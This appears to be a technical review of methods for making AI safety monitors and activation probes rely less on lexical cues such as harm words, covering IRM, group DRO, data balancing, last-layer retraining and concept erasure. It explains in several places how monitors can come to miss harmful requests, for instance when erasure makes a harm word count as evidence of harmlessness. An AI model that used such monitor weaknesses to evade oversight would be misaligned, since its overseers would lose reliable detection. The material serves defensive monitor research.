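For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them on inputs that are sufficiently different. In high dimensions its IRMv1 penalty is tiny, because almost no training examples fall where it uses those features. On distant test data it behaves like ERM, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that gradient training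 would find it.

A large text monitor that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no penalty left to reduce. If a fine-tuned language model classifies every training example correctly with log-odds of 6, the derivative is only about −0.015 in each environment and its square about 0.0002, no matter how the model reached those scores. Linear probes have the same problem when a cue nearly separates the classes by itself, as final punctuation does for AdvBench and Alpaca.

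### When the practical penalty favours the cue

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling all the scores together would help. A classifier can pass while being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, if the errors cancel out. The original IRM constraint would rule out such a classifier, because a more flexible one could correct the two kinds of error separately.

Kamath and colleagues showed that such cancellation occurs even with two binary features. In one example, the reliable feature was wrong 10% of the time everywhere, and the cue was wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where the cue was wrong 90% of the time, the squared loss was 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. Adding more training environments of the same kind would not help if the cue was wrong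 less than 28% of the time in each.

With cross-entropy loss, this failure can arise when the reliable feature is wrong less than about 7.7% of the time. It doesn't arise in the toy data above, where meaning is wrong 20% of the time, but it could if the monitor read meaning accurately enough to bring that error rate below 7.7%. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the cue is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. The IRMv1 solution gives the cue a weight of 2.04, more than the ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 that ERM would give it.

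At a 50% threshold, the reliable feature still determines every verdict in that example, because its weight of 2.94 is larger than the harm word's 2.04. The harm word matters more at a stricter threshold. A request that looks harmful in meaning but has no harm word gets log-odds of 2.94 − 2.04 = 0.90, a probability of 71%, so a monitor that flags only above 90% would miss it. With a harm word, the same request would score over 99%.

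In neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. Sampling noise was a separate problem. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates of both features by up to half a percentage point, in three environments where the reliable feature was wrong 25% of the time, the limiting solution became a classifier that gives every input a score of zero. A moderate λ avoided this, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

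### Comparison with tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared IRM, ERM and seven other methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. They gave every method the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts, and tested each on an environment absent from training. The results depended on which data they used to choose each method's settings.

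| Data used to choose settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The figures average over the choice of test environment, so they are not directly comparable with the original 66.9%. They still show that IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST almost vanishes without access to test data. Models that use colour score better on held-out examples from the training environments, so tuning on those examples selects against the invariance that IRM is meant to produce.

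These results are weaker evidence against IRM than the averages suggest, because Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the link between input and label changes. In the others, the environments differ mostly in how the images look, for example photographs versus cartoons, and there is no particular reason to expect IRM to help. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) tests these cases separately with new versions of Colored MNIST, including one in which the right label for a given image stays the same and only the mix of images changes.

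Arjovsky and colleagues themselves suggested that ERM should often succeed when people label the data, because annotators work from the input and apply the same judgement everywhere. Safety labels are usually of this kind. The full text of a request largely settles its label, even if the word "bomb" does not, and the word's correlation with the label comes from how developers collected the examples. Broader data could therefore fix the problem without an invariance penalty.

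A developer using IRM needs some data in which the cue misleads, such as XSTest, to choose λ. The developer could instead add that data to the training set, so IRM would have to outperform ordinary training on the enlarged dataset to be worth using.

### Later variants

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the penalty with a game in which each environment has its own classifier and the combined prediction settles at an equilibrium. It reports accuracy similar to or better than the original method's, with much less variation between runs.

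Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, instead require the average score for each label to match across environments. Their practical version compares the average of score times label, with labels coded as +1 and −1. In the toy data, this average is 1.98 in source A and 1.54 in source B for the cue-only classifier, and 0.83 in both sources for the meaning-only classifier. The constraint forces a linear classifier to give the cue zero weight, avoiding the failure Kamath and colleagues found. In image experiments, the method performed much better than IRMv1. But its guarantee still requires more environments than spurious feature dimensions, and the classifier that adds two opposing cues also satisfies the constraint.

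More recently, researchers have tried to make the penalty less dependent on hand-set weights and known environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) use absolute values of the gradient and learn the penalty weight during training. They report improvements over the fixed-weight version in most tests. They also build on ZIN, a 2022 method that infers environments from extra information about each example.

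The method in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) needs only the order in which the data arrived. A detector looks for changes over time in the model's representation, and training penalises the model when the detector finds any. This could suit a monitor trained on dated traffic, in which attackers' phrasing changes from month to month. But new kinds of harm also change the traffic, so the method might remove features that the monitor needs. Majumdar tested it on numerical data and a simulated robot, so its value for text is uncertain.

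### What could serve as environments for a monitor

Source datasets are hard to use as environments because many, such as AdvBench and Alpaca, contain only one label. If each were its own environment, raising every score would always lower the loss on AdvBench, and lowering every score would always lower it on Alpaca, so the penalty could never reach zero for a useful classifier. Combining the two into one environment lets the monitor predict the label from each dataset's style.

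XSTest contains both safe and unsafe prompts, with alarming words in each group. Suppose harm words agree with the label in 95% of an ordinary source and 50% of an equally large source like XSTest. The cue-only derivatives would be about ±0.22, twice those in the toy data, which would give IRM a strong signal. But a source like this would also help ordinary training rely less on the cue, because pooled agreement would fall to 72.5% and the cue would get a weight of 0.97, compared with 1.39 for meaning.

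Attack families could serve as training environments if each came with harmless requests in the same format, such as harmless stories alongside harmful requests disguised as stories. Otherwise, the monitor could identify attacks by their format alone. Languages are less promising if the developer translates one dataset into each of them, because a translated harm word will usually predict the label about as well as the original. How well harm words predict the label would be more likely to vary if the data were written independently in each language.

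Using different data generators may help with cues that come from one language model's writing habits, like those in Schwarz's matched pairs. Pairs written by a second model, or by people, could show which cues are specific to the first model, but would not expose habits that all the writers share.

The link between meaning and label also has to stay the same across datasets, and it may not if they follow different safety policies or differ in difficulty. If meaning agreed with the label in 80% of examples in one dataset and 90% in another, a meaning-only classifier would have derivatives of ±0.087, not far below the cue's ±0.110, so IRM would penalise the feature it is supposed to keep.

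Before training a monitor, a developer can check whether the candidate environments differ enough to be useful by fitting a word-based classifier to the pooled data and computing its derivative in each environment. With 500 requests per source, the standard error in the toy example is about 0.02 for source A and 0.035 for source B, so derivatives of ±0.11 can be distinguished from zero. If the cue agreed with the label for 91% of requests in one source and 89% in the other, the derivatives would be only ±0.022. Reducing the standard error to half that size, 0.011, would take about 3,600 requests per source.

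## Does training on the worst-served group remove the shortcut?

Training on the worst-served group can remove a shortcut if developers know the cue, have enough correctly labelled examples where the cue points to the wrong label, and keep the model from memorising those examples. In most tests, balancing the groups has worked about as well. For an activation probe, both approaches largely mean fitting the probe on balanced data.

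Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the data by cue and label rather than by source, so that some groups consist entirely of examples in which the cue misleads. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in g

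The training algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, starting with equal weights. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

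### The toy data, with and without label errors

The toy data has two groups of 450 requests in which the cue agrees with the label and two groups of 50 in which it does not. The best classifier for the pooled data has an average loss of 0.10 in the large groups and 1.67 in the small ones. If η is 0.1 and those losses stay the same, ten updates per group raise each small group's weight from 25% to 41% and lower each large group's from 25% to 9%. In practice the model changes too, so the losses even out.

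The optimal classifier gives the cue a weight of 0 and the meaning a weight of 1.39. A positive weight on the cue would raise the loss in the small groups, and a negative weight would raise it in the large ones. Accuracy is 80% in every group. The group weights return to 25% each, so weighting the groups equally gives the same classifier.

Label errors change this because they make up a larger share of the small groups. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of requests at random. The group labelled "harmless, with a harm word" then gains nine harmful requests and loses one harmless one, so 16% of its 58 requests are really harmful. The optimum now gives the cue a weight of −0.14 and lowers the weight on meaning to 1.13, which changes no verdicts at a 50% threshold.

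The damage is much greater for a monitor that reads meaning perfectly. With ordinary training on the same labels, it would ignore the cue and give every harmful request a 98% probability of harm. Group DRO would give the cue a weight of −2.55, making a harm word strong evidence that a request is harmless. Harmful requests would then score 99.8% without a harm word but 79% with one, so a monitor that flags only scores above 90% would miss every harmful request containing a harm word. Simple balancing would cause the same misses, since those requests would score 87%. Developers should therefore check the labels in the small groups by hand before giving those groups more weight.

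### Results on text

Two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are standard tests. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is to rely on negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the model must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is to rely on mentions of an identity such as a religion or gender. This task is closer to a safety monitor's than MultiNLI's is.

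Most of the table's figures come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The balancing row comes from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which cut every group down to the size of the smallest.

| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
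|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| Balancing by discarding data | – | 68.9% | – | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

All three methods raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by about 15 points. Average accuracy drops by 3 to 5 points for the two methods with average-accuracy figures. Only about 11% of the comments are toxic, so extra false alarms probably account for most of that drop. These accuracies use the default threshold, and a monitor allowed to flag only 1% of harmless requests could perform quite differently.

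The benchmark paper *WILDS* (2020) reports a similar gain from group DRO on CivilComments, from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the benchmark's nine other datasets, group DRO did slightly or clearly worse than ERM. Those datasets test models at least partly on new sources, such as hospitals absent from training, and group DRO only protects against changes in the mix of groups it has seen. IRM reached 66.3% on CivilComments, but *WILDS* attributes that gain to an implementation that sampled rare groups more often.

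### Why large networks need regularization

When Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, group DRO barely changed worst-group test accuracy on two of three datasets, but raised it from 60.0% to 76.9% on the third, a set of bird images. On MultiNLI, after 20 passes through the data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 99.0% on the training data but only 66.4% on test data, against 65.7% for standard training (ERM). The network had memorized the rare examples. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, changing the group weights usually has little effect because there is hardly any loss left to weight.

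Stopping training after three passes through the data raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 77.7%, while ERM stayed at 66.0%. A network that can't fit all the training data will get some examples wrong, and group DRO keeps those errors from falling mainly on the rare groups. On images, a strong penalty on large weights worked as well as early stopping, but it did not help the language model on MultiNLI.

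Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. In the toy data, this would add three times as much to the groups of 50 as to the groups of 450. On Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background predicts the type of bird, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

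### Balancing the groups instead

Balancing can mean sampling rare groups more often or discarding data from common ones. Discarding data leaves 200 of the 1,000 requests in the toy data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text datasets, was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for extra sampling, 78.8% for discarding data and 80.5% for group DRO. Discarding data was about seven times faster than group DRO.

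Group DRO's lead comes almost entirely from MultiNLI, where it beat both kinds of balancing by more than 8 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few MultiNLI sentences contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and cutting all six groups to 1,521 examples leaves only 4% of the data. Sagawa and colleagues also found that extra sampling did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Group DRO may therefore be better suited to a cue that appears in only a small part of a monitor's training data than to one that appears almost everywhere.

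### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut has failed to learn the right feature or has learned it but gives it too little weight. A network trained by ERM on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they removed the backgrounds from the test images, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background often overrode what it had learned.

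Their method, deep feature reweighting (also called last-layer retraining), follows from this. They train the whole network by ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

A network can learn features that help identify toxicity even when its training data strongly favors the shortcut. In one experiment on CivilComments, the first-stage training data contained only toxic comments that mentioned an identity and non-toxic comments that did not. The network's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 66.5%. The method still requires balanced data, but in the second stage instead of the first.

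The balanced examples should also be new to the network. On CivilComments, retraining on held-out examples gave 70.1%, compared with 58.0% for retraining on examples already used in the first stage. A network's representations of rare examples it has memorised differ from its representations of new ones, so a last layer fitted to the memorised examples transfers poorly.

### An activation probe is already a last layer

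When the monitor is a probe, the watched model's developer has already done the first stage, and the second stage is just fitting the probe on balanced groups. The watched model usually hasn't trained on the monitor's labels, so memorised examples should be less of a problem.

The effect is easiest to see for a probe whose direction is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless activation. In the toy data, 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones contain a harm word, so the difference includes 80% of the shift that a harm word causes. With balanced groups, both figures are 50%, and the shift cancels if a harm word moves activations by the same amount in both classes.

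Group DRO should add little to a linear probe. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression on fixed activations, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as group DRO. Group DRO can help find those weights, but once they are known, ordinary weighted training is enough.

Weighting the training examples may have no effect if a probe can separate them perfectly. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues explain that unregularized logistic regression then converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it and not on their weights. A probe with thousands of input features and a few hundred examples will often be able to separate them perfectly. Discarding data can still move the boundary by removing some of the examples nearest to it.

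Regularization restores the effect of the weights but introduces its own bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual squared penalty favours directions along which activations vary most, and a cue may lie along one of them. Whitening rescales the activations to remove this preference and can be combined with last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues penalized the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares, which lets the classifier drop features entirely. On Waterbirds, with about 500 balanced examples and 2,048 features, this raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

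Balanced data can't help a probe find a feature that the watched model doesn't represent in a usable form. Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to testing this when they retrained only the last layer of image networks that had not been fine-tuned for the task. This reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, slightly below the 92.9% with fine-tuning. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it reached only 73.1%, compared with 88.3% with fine-tuning. A large language model probably represents harmful intent better than a general image network represents hair colour, but that will vary with the kind of harm.

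The choice of layer also affects worst-group accuracy. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. Selecting features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A probe's designer can easily apply this by comparing layers on balanced data or by training the probe on several layers together.

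### The cost of naming and labelling cues

Finding harm words takes only a keyword search, and the MultiNLI groups come from a list of four negation words, but labelling how directly a request is phrased requires people or another model. Filling the rare groups may take more work than labelling them, since someone has to find or write harmful requests that contain no harm words.

Developers need group labels even if they train by ERM, because they have to choose between models. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the methods they tested lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group test accuracy. Small validation groups make the choice of model noisy. With 50 examples in a group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut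 Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO and last-layer retraining on images with very few minority examples, and found that this scarcity made model selection unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the imbalance was severe. Other methods try to infer the hard groups during training.

Group DRO can fail to remove the shortcut if the developer groups the data by the wrong cue. Suppose the toy data is grouped by whether requests are commands, which is unrelated to harm words once the label is known. The harm word then agrees with the label in 90% of every group, and group DRO leaves the word's weight at 2.20. A cue closely related to the real one works much better. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender, the real cue in CelebA, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was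 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

That experiment had 64 groups, because five yes-or-no attributes and two labels give 2⁶ combinations. Ten attributes would give 2,048. If three independent cues each agreed with the label 90% of the time, a set of 500 harmful requests would contain, on average, 0.5 requests in which all three disagreed with it. Merging cues reduces the number of groups. For CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained group DRO with one attribute recording whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities. Merging works better for harm words, which all point towards the same label, than for a mixture of unrelated cues.

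Balancing the data for known cues also leaves unknown ones in place. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) says last-layer retraining needs "a small dataset unaffected by spurious features". That is a much stronger condition than equal numbers of requests with and without harm words.

### A test on a safety filter

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested group DRO on a text filter for image-generation prompts. Existing filters treated the same content differently in some English dialects than in Standard American English. One wrongly flagged 16% of harmless standard prompts but 44% of their Chicano English versions. Kim and colleagues retrained the small language model behind that filter using 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels.

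When 99.5% of the training prompts were in standard English, worst-group accuracy averaged 84.6% for ERM, 90.8% for ERM with balanced sampling and 91.5% for group DRO. Results varied by 17 to 20 points between runs, so the difference between balanced sampling and group DRO means little, and even the gain from balanced sampling over plain ERM is uncertain. Only about 21 training prompts were in dialect, or two per group. With twice as many, plain ERM reached 99.5% worst-group accuracy, so adding about 20 dialect prompts helped more than changing the training method.

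This is a weak test of shortcut removal because the dialects were rare in the training data but didn't predict harm there. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, and accuracy near 100% suggests they were easy to tell apart. Other recent work uses group DRO for different purposes. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by difficulty. There appears to be no published test of group DRO on activation probes for safety.

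## Can lexical information be deleted from a representation?

Lexical information can be deleted only in a limited sense. After adversarial training, a new classifier can usually still detect the cue. Projection methods can hide a cue from linear classifiers. But when the cue correlates with harm, projection can make a linear monitor treat harm words as evidence that a request is harmless. Balancing the data before projection avoids this. In text monitors, switching off a few internal components has greatly reduced reliance on refusal phrases, though some monitors then raised more false alarms.

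### Adversarial removal and gradient reversal

Adversarial removal trains three parts together. An encoder h turns a text x into a representation. A task classifier c predicts the label y from that representation, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the cue z, such as whether the text contains a harm word. The adversary learns to predict z, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail and the task classifier succeed:

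adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z)

L is the loss, and λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary.

Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the backward pass, before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's update then hurts the adversary instead of helping it, so ordinary gradient descent can update all three parts at once.

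Even if the adversary ends up at chance, the cue may still be in the representation. The result shows only that one particular adversary can't detect it at that point in training.

### What a new classifier can recover

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested the method on tweets. Their models predicted a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary predicted the writer's race (estimated from location and wording), gender or age. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%, and the adversary's accuracy fell to about that level every time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and used its output to train a new classifier with the same design as the adversary.

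| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but little about gender or age. Making the adversary larger, raising λ and using up to five adversaries at once helped in some settings, but none of these changes removed an attribute completely. Setting λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to chance.

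Another of their experiments is closer to the safety case, where a monitor's cue is correlated with its label. They made race correlate with sentiment, with an 80:20 split in one class and the reverse in the other. A new classifier then recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without adversarial training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8% with one adversary and 71.5% with five, although part of that drop may reflect the loss of a useful shortcut.

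Rare words may explain some of the information that remained. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted the writer's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words get too few updates during training for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carry. This could be a problem for monitors, since many slang terms for drugs and weapons are also rare.

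Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, used an adversary that needs no list of cues. On SNLI, a language-inference dataset like MultiNLI, a classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The adversary therefore predicted the label from the hypothesis alone. Training against it lowered accuracy on the full task only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary did poorly, as intended. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis encoder's output did nearly as well as a model trained on hypotheses from the start.

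The lexical information that remains may come from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Belinkov and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training, and a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even when the encoder on top of them had random weights. Adversarial training that also changed the embeddings might remove more of this information.

A model may still rely less on a cue that remains in its representation. In a companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), the same kind of adversary improved accuracy on 9 of 12 other test sets, by up to 6.5 points, but the researchers chose the settings for each test set using that set's development data. On a subset of SNLI filtered to exclude examples with hypothesis-only cues, accuracy fell 1.75 points from 68.0%.

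### Frozen activations leave the adversary nothing to change

Gradient reversal works by changing the encoder. For an activation probe, the encoder is the monitored model itself, which stays fixed, so an adversary that reads the activations directly will recover the same lexical cue after training as before.

The developer can give gradient reversal something to change by adding a learned projection A between the activations a and the probe. The probe and the adversary then both read Aa, and the adversary's reversed gradients update A. If A is linear and the probe has weights v, the final score is v · (Aa) = (Aᵀv) · a, so the monitor is still a linear probe on a. The projection therefore doesn't let the monitor compute anything new, but it can change which probe training finds.

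Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analysed this arrangement in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They proved that, under certain conditions, some projection that keeps part of the cue gives the task classifier a wider margin than a clean projection would, and leaves the adversary no more accurate. Training can therefore select the projection that keeps part of the cue, and the adversary's accuracy will not show that the cue remains.

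In their experiments, which also fine-tuned the encoder, adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount. It made no significant difference on two Twitter datasets. It also made a classifier that had ignored the cue start using it.

### Erasure by projection

Projection methods suit probes better because they edit the activations after the watched model has computed them. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) fits a linear classifier that predicts the cue, removes the component of the activations along the classifier's direction, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than chance. If u is the unit vector in that direction, one round replaces each activation vector a with a − (u · a)u. One round is rarely enough; in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), new probes regained their original accuracy after a single direction was deleted. RLACE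 (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) trains a projection against a linear adversary.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs neither repeated rounds nor an adversary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every feature has zero covariance with the cue:

Cov(a′, z) = 0

Here a′ is the edited activation, and the loss can be cross-entropy or any other convex loss. For a yes-or-no cue, the condition means that the average edited activation is the same with and without the cue. Many edits satisfy it, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

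a′ = a − g · [gᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [gᵀΣ⁻¹g]

The vector g is the covariance between the activations and the cue, μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit removes one direction for each yes-or-no cue. When *LEACE* compared methods for removing part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and classifiers could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

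LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes of face images from the representations of four image models. On new images, linear classifiers could barely recover the erased attributes (average AUROC 0.54–0.55), but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. This limit matters less for linear probes, which can't use the information the neural networks found, than for text monitors, which have further nonlinear layers.

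Even when the guarantee holds, a cue can still affect predictions among examples with the same label. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's recall differed between men and women in the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

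### Erasure in the worked example

The toy data show how erasure can go wrong for a linear monitor. Cue is +1 if the request has a harm word, meaning is +1 if the request looks harmful, and label is +1 if it is harmful. Each is −1 otherwise. Cue agrees with the label in 90% of requests, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Meaning agrees with the label in 80%, so their correlation is 0.6. Cue and meaning are independent given the label, so the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

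Each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so cue has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.48 with meaning. A linear score p × cue + q × meaning has zero covariance with cue only if p + 0.48q = 0. Every linear score left after erasure is therefore, apart from a constant, a multiple of

meaning − 0.48 × cue

LEACE gives the same result, replacing the pair (cue, meaning) with (0, meaning − 0.48 × cue).

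| Meaning looks | Harm word | Score after erasure | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 1.48 | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful | Yes | 0.52 | 72% | 2% |
| Harmless | No | −0.52 | 2% | 72% |
| Harmless | Yes | −1.48 | 18% | 8% |

With a threshold of zero, the monitor follows meaning, catching 80% of harmful requests and flagging 20% of harmless ones. With a stricter threshold of 1, it flags only requests that look harmful and have no harm word. It then catches 8% of harmful requests and flags 18% of harmless ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Its AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.80 for meaning alone.

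The problem arises because requests that look harmful contain harm words more often, so a score based on meaning alone would still be correlated with harm words. Requiring zero covariance forces the score to cancel that correlation by subtracting some of the harm-word cue, so a harm word then makes a request seem less harmful. A learned projection that fully defeats a linear adversary must meet the same condition, so it has the same flaw.

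The cue hasn't disappeared either. Each of the four scores in the table corresponds to one value of the cue, so a small neural network could recover the cue perfectly.

Choosing a different eraser doesn't help if the developer then refits the probe. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. It also proves that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions once a developer refits an unregularized linear classifier. With regularization the predictions can differ, but in the toy data every linear score would still be a multiple of meaning − 0.48 × cue.

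He and colleagues proved a more general version of the conflict and measured it on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. The correlation was almost as strong as in the toy data, with a collapsed lung in 88% of images that showed a tube and 11% of those that didn't. After LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. For distinguishing collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither, it fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while for collapsed lungs without a tube it fell from 0.89 to 0.81. As in the toy example, the cue now counted against the correct answer.

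### Balancing before erasing

To avoid the problem, one can balance the four groups in the toy data before fitting the eraser, either by discarding data or by weighting the groups equally. Cue is then uncorrelated with the label and therefore with meaning, so the condition becomes p = 0 and LEACE replaces (cue, meaning) with (0, meaning). A linear probe on the result catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 20% of harmless ones, whether or not the requests contain harm words.

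Ordinary training on the balanced data would already give the cue zero weight, as the previous section showed. Erasure helps only if the developer also wants to use the unbalanced data. The developer could fit an eraser on 200 balanced requests, apply it to all 1,000, and then train the probe on the full set.

The method of He et al. has a similar effect without balancing, because it removes the covariance between activations and the cue separately within each label. In the toy data, cue and meaning are independent among harmful requests and among harmless ones, so this deletes the cue and leaves meaning intact. On the X-rays, it raised the linear probe's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.865, recovering about three-quarters of what LEACE had lost. On the face images, where most cues were only weakly related to the task, it had no clear overall advantage.

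Both approaches need enough examples of the rare groups. The guarantees are exact only on the data used to fit the eraser, and the error on new data grows with the number of activation features relative to the number of examples. The X-ray eraser had 768 features but only about 100 images showing a tube and no collapsed lung. Activations from large language models often have several thousand features, so 50 requests per group would probably be too few.

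### Why INLP can delete the wrong direction

INLP uses a classifier to locate the cue, but Kumar and colleagues showed that this classifier may find the wrong direction. It can use task features even when the cue's own features are enough to predict the cue perfectly. This happens if the task features help on the examples closest to its decision boundary, because using them widens the margin.

Suppose, for example, that the activations have two coordinates, one for the cue and one for meaning. In some requests the cue coordinate is weak, at +1 or −1, and the meaning coordinate has the same value. In the rest the cue coordinate is strong, at +3 or −3, and the meaning coordinate can be +1 or −1. A classifier that predicts the cue from its own coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally also makes no errors but has a margin of about 1.41,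 so maximum-margin training produces this one.

INLP then deletes the diagonal direction. A monitor that previously read only the meaning coordinate now reads (meaning − cue)/2. For a request with a strong harm word and a harmful meaning, this is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the monitor passes it. Among requests with strong cues, the monitor now flags exactly those without harm words. A second round would delete the only remaining direction, which would also remove the information about meaning.

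Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that didn't use the cue, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation words were correlated with the label, but not when they were uncorrelated, which is further evidence for balancing the data first. Stopping INLP early could leave the classifier more reliant on the cue than before. In a synthetic task where cue and label agreed 80% of the time, when accuracy began to drop, changing the cue moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

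LEACE avoids this problem because it uses covariances rather than a fitted classifier and doesn't keep deleting directions. It still fails to separate cue from meaning when the two are correlated.

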